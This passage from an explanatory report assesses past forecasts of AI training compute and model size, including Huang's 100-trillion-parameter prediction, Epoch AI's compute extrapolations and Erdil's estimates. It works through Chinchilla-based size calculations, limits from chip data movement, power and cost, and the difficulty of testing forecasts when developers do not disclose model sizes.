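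An estimate based on chip supply gave a similar date. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million accelerators reached data centres each year. By the end of 2025, training one model on the trend line would have required every accelerator in every data centre for three years. Because the trend grows tenfold a year, an error of a factor of ten in the number of chips would move that date by only a year, so such limits can be useful even when their inputs are rough.

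Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years if it had not already. They were less accurate in expecting future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, according to an estimate Our World in Data published that December. That is still about 10,000 times below the 2018 trend line.

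### Forecasts of model size

At NVIDIA's conference in April 2021, chief executive Jensen Huang said model sizes were doubling every two and a half months. He expected models with several trillion parameters by 2022 and more than 100 trillion by 2023 (Rev, *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12*, 2021).

The forecast came from a chart in the NVIDIA (2021) slides that plots seven language models, from ELMo with 94 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The chart's heading is a prediction of 100-trillion-parameter models by 2023. Size doubled about every two and a half months from ELMo in February 2018 to GPT-3 in May 2020, but much of that rise came from the single jump to GPT-3. Huang also said that size had grown 3,000-fold in three years, which is a doubling every 3.1 months. At the faster rate, models would have reached 100 trillion parameters in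 the spring of 2022, so the forecast implies some slowing.

NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's 2021 forecast of models with 100 trillion parameters by 2023 was far too high. The usual estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, is 1.8 trillion, and even the largest disclosed model in 2026 has only one thirty-sixth of the forecast number. His prediction of multi-trillion-parameter models by 2022 came true if sparse models count, since Alibaba had announced M6-10T in October 2021. NVIDIA also had a commercial interest in the forecast. Huang said that even a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on the company's own supercomputer, so the world would need many more of its systems.

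A model with 100 trillion parameters was conceivable under the assumptions of 2021. Lohn and Musser used the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate that training one would take 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion. That is about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of what GPT-6 Astra used. Under the same law, the best model size for GPT-6 Astra's compute would be about 180 trillion parameters. But by the time developers had that much compute, they no longer believed that training such a large model was the best way to use it.

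Villalobos and colleagues made a more cautious forecast in 2022. NVIDIA had shown that 3,072 GPUs could train a dense model with a trillion parameters, and Summit, a US supercomputer, had 27,648 GPUs. They inferred that dense models with more than 10 trillion parameters would probably need memory outside the GPUs, larger supercomputers or links between supercomputers. No known dense model is large enough to test this. Their reasoning probably puts the limit in the wrong place, because NVIDIA used 3,072 GPUs to save time, not because the model needed that much memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states of a 10-trillion-parameter model would fit on 2,000 GPUs with 80 GB each.

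They also predicted that after a jump in the size of the largest model used for a task, smaller notable models would stop competing on it. That prediction failed within a few years. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored better overall than the original GPT-4.

Erdil attached probabilities to two forecasts in December 2024:

- There was about an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. This was probably right, but nobody can confirm it. Against the usual figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, Li's central estimates put Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.0 trillion) and Grok 4 (2.0 trillion) above it and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.9 trillion) below. Li's method gives GPT-4 itself only 620 billion, and by that measure all three are larger. The error ranges are too wide to settle the matter.
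- There was about a 60 percent chance that the largest sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. That period runs until about 2028. If it began with models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, the forecast fails only if one appears with at least 20 to 30 trillion. Nothing announced so far comes close.

Erdil estimated that a version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to about 100 trillion parameters, could run on 2024 hardware at 10 to 20 tokens per second for about $3,000 per million tokens. Erdil doubted that many customers would pay close to what it costs to hire a person, and guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters would do better by spending more compute on reasoning, a guess that fits the models disclosed in 2026.

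### Forecasting compute, then converting

Compute growth since 2020 has been much steadier than growth in size. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* put the doubling time since the start of deep learning at six months, which is fourfold growth a year. Applying that rate to two earlier models gives these forecasts for September 2026:

| Starting point | Forecast compute | Compared with the GPT-6 Astra estimate (9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
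|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.2 times too high |
| Gopher, December 2021 | 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.2 times too low |

These are small errors for a quantity that grew about 3,000-fold. Epoch AI's article expressed doubt that growth so much faster than Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in chips, could last many years. So far, the simple extrapolation has been more accurate than this argument against it.

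To turn compute into model size, a forecaster needs a rule for dividing it between parameters and data. With the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best size for a dense model is

N = √(C/120)

Because of the square root, size grows at half the logarithmic rate of compute. Our World in Data puts growth in the compute of notable models at about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or 0.63 OOM per year. The matching growth in size is 0.32 OOM per year, a doubling about every 11 months. For GPT-6 Astra,

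N = √(9.4 × 10²⁶/120) ≈ 2.8 trillion parameters

trained on 56 trillion tokens. It is a coincidence that the largest disclosed models also have 2.8 trillion parameters. The formula describes a dense model, whereas those models are sparse.

The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the compute estimate. Our World in Data explains that Epoch AI marks each entry in its database as accurate to within a factor of about 3, 10 or 31. For GPT-6 Astra, a compute error of a factor of 3 would put the size between 1.6 and 4.9 trillion parameters, and a factor of 31 between 0.5 and 16 trillion.

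Using the formula to calculate compute from model size shows how unrealistic the rising size trends had become. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, a dense model with 120 trillion parameters would need about 1,700 times the compute, and one with 8,600 trillion would need over nine million times the compute.

### Serving cost, sparsity and reinforcement learning

The formula ignores the cost of running the finished model, which is why developers often train smaller models on more text. With r tokens per parameter, the formula becomes N = √(C/6r), and the ratios of actual models give quite different sizes for the same 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

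| Tokens per active parameter | Model with about this ratio | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 2.8 trillion | 56 trillion |
| 39 | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.0 trillion | 78 trillion |
| 210 | Llama 3 70B | 0.9 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 880 | MAI-Base-1 | 0.4 trillion | 370 trillion |

Sparsity, by contrast, raises total size. N in the formula is the number of active parameters, and the disclosed sparse models of 2026 use only 3 to 5 percent of their parameters on each token. If 2.8 trillion active parameters were 3 percent of a model, its total would be over 90 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the 20-to-1 ratio on dense models, so there is little reason to expect exactly the same ratio in sparse ones.

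Reinforcement learning adds compute that is a poor guide to a model's size. The database counts all training compute, including the stages after pre-training. The formula gives 2.8 trillion parameters for GPT-6 Astra, but it would give 2.0 trillion if half of the model's compute went into those later stages, and 0.9 trillion if nine tenths did. Much of the compute for reinforcement learning goes into generating text rather than updating the model, as in Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning run. Compute used to generate training text with another model also inflates the size estimate.

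Developers make all these choices, and outsiders often learn of none of them. A compute forecast can therefore be accurate to within a factor of two or three while the model size derived from it is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Why more chips eventually stop helping

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run could become before chips spend too much time waiting for data. The calculation assumes a three-month run and the best combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. With 2024 technology, utilization starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Faster links between servers could raise this threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, a run becomes impossible even at low utilization.

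One bottleneck is inside the chip. An H100 GPU can perform about 299 multiply-and-add operations in 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes MNK such operations and moves at least MK + KN + MN bytes. The chip is therefore fully busy only if

1/M + 1/N + 1/K ≤ 1/299

Spreading a model over more chips cuts its matrices into smaller pieces. When the chips multiply square matrices, each side must be at least about 900 elements long, or the arithmetic units sit idle while data loads from memory.

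Traffic between chips also grows with cluster size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, considering network traffic alone, a larger cluster should split the work further in every way at once. With 16 times as many GPUs, the best plan has twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as many GPUs sharing each layer. Even then, each GPU has to send and receive more data per arithmetic operation.

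The hardest limit comes from work that has to happen in order. A layer cannot start before the previous layer has finished, and a training step cannot start before the previous update. Within one layer and one step, the work that chips can share is proportional to the size of the layer times the batch. If depth stays fixed, layer size grows with the number of parameters, as C^(1/2). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns, to grow only as about C^(1/6). The shared work then grows as

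C^(1/2) × C^(1/6) = C^(2/3)

Using a thousand times as much compute in the same time requires a thousand times as many chips, but there is only a hundred times as much work to share among them at any moment, so each chip gets a tenth as much per layer and step. The number of steps grows as C^(1/2)/C^(1/6) = C^(1/3), where C is compute, so ten times as many must fit into the same three months. Eventually the delay in sending even a small message takes up all the time available for a layer.

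Kaplan's scaling law had implied that the number of training steps would barely increase, so this problem became more serious when developers switched to the larger datasets that Chinchilla's scaling law called for.

Idle time in pipelines is less of an obstacle than it was in 2021. A newer schedule postpones computing the parameter gradients, which no other stage needs, until a GPU would otherwise be idle. This can eliminate the idle time completely, but it requires about twice the memory.

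Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better hardware might extend the limits by up to two orders of magnitude. Beyond that, developers would need much larger batches, perhaps through sparsity, or wider models with fewer layers. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape hardly affects its loss, which suggests that wider models could work, but the models they tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The batch-size exponent is also a conjecture. Real runs may hit the limits earlier, because the calculation leaves out some operations, such as part of the attention mechanism, and assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts.

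GPT-6 Astra was trained with about a tenth of 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute for the largest runs kept growing 4.3-fold a year, it would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 10³¹ in early 2033. By the Chinchilla rule, these two limits correspond to dense models of about 9 trillion and 290 trillion parameters.

### Memory, power, money and time

Memory is unlikely to limit dense models of that size. Fewer than 2,000 H100s with 80 GB each could hold the model states of a 9-trillion-parameter model. Performing 10²⁸ operations in three months would take about 1.6 million H100s, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization. Even a sparse model with 3 percent of its parameters active would need only about 60,000 GPUs for its model states.

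Power is a more serious constraint. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1.6 million of them would use up to 1.1 gigawatts before cooling and networking, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips need less energy for the same arithmetic, but the compute used in the largest training runs has grown much faster than chips' energy efficiency.

Cost would probably stop the trend before the delays between chips did. At Lohn and Musser's 2021 price of $450 per petaFLOP/s-day, which assumes perfect utilization, GPT-6 Astra's compute would have cost $4.9 billion, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would cost $52 billion, and a run of 10³¹ FLOP would cost $52 trillion. The cost of the largest run would fall to about $8 trillion by 2033 if compute per dollar doubles every four years, or to just over $1 trillion if it doubles every two.

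Developers have also increased compute by training for longer, which cannot continue indefinitely because a model that takes years to train may be outdated when it is finished. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that even if developers accepted three-year runs, the trend would reach that limit in 2031, with an 80 percent interval from 2028 to 2039. In Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018, longer runs contributed a factor of 1.53 a year. Without them, annual growth would fall from about fourfold to 2.6-fold.

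Larger projects also take longer to prepare. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between the start of a project and the release of its product. Investors who are unsure of the returns will want to see how one generation sells before they pay for the next. If the next tenfold increase takes 1.6 years, as at the current rate, and each later one takes a year longer than the one before, a thousandfold increase would take almost eight years instead of about five.

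The same article estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year. The largest training runs have grown faster, by about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. Training runs can grow faster than a company's stock of chips for a while by lasting longer or using a larger share of the chips, but neither the length nor the share can keep increasing for many years.

### Whether to extrapolate compute

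Extrapolating compute over a few years is still reasonable. Tenfold annual growth ended early, as some had warned, but fourfold growth did not. Epoch AI found that compute grew 4- to 5-fold a year among notable models, the ten largest models at each date, language models, and the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. This agreement makes the trend less likely to depend on how the models were chosen, though the groups overlap.

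CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, judged that private companies could pay for a very large further increase without new kinds of chips. It thought effective compute could reach about a million times the amount used for GPT-4. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as hardware, so this figure does not imply a million times as many operations or a model of any particular size.

Over longer periods the arguments for a slowdown become stronger, because several causes of growth have limits of their own and only some of them need to bind. These three projections start from GPT-6 Astra:

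| Growth in compute | Compute at the end of 2030 | Best size for a dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold a year, the current trend | 4.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 62 trillion |
| 2.6-fold a year, if runs stop getting longer | 5.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 22 trillion |
| Doubling every 20 months, the rate before deep learning | 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7 trillion |

The first projection is 46 times the level at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to fall with 2024 technology, so it requires better links between chips as well as more money. The projected sizes are best read as another way to express compute. Active parameters will stay well below these sizes if developers keep using sparse models and training on large amounts of text.

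A slowdown would also affect forecasts of what AI systems can do. METR, an evaluation group, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it can complete at a given reliability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that time horizons grow in proportion to compute growth, partly because companies need compute to discover better algorithms. Under OpenAI's compute projection, models would complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The calculation has limited experimental support, and it assumes that software improvements cannot accelerate progress by themselves. If they can, the delay could be much shorter.

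### Testing forecasts without disclosed sizes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither the size nor the training compute of their leading models. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, but another model may have used more compute because so many figures are missing.

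The estimates vary in quality. According to Epoch AI, some rest on leaks, partial information about hardware or a developer's mention of "months" of training. When other evidence is scarce, a model's compute can be estimated from its benchmark scores. Such an estimate cannot be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, and an estimate based on the performance of earlier models may make growth look more regular than it was.

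This uncertainty matters more for some forecasts than for others. Even if an undisclosed model had 15 trillion parameters, predictions of 120 trillion or 8,600 trillion would still be far too high, and no plausible error in the compute figure for GPT-6 Astra would put it back on OpenAI's 2018 trend line. But the outcome of Erdil's first forecast depends on whether a few models are somewhat above or below 1.8 trillion parameters, which only their developers know.
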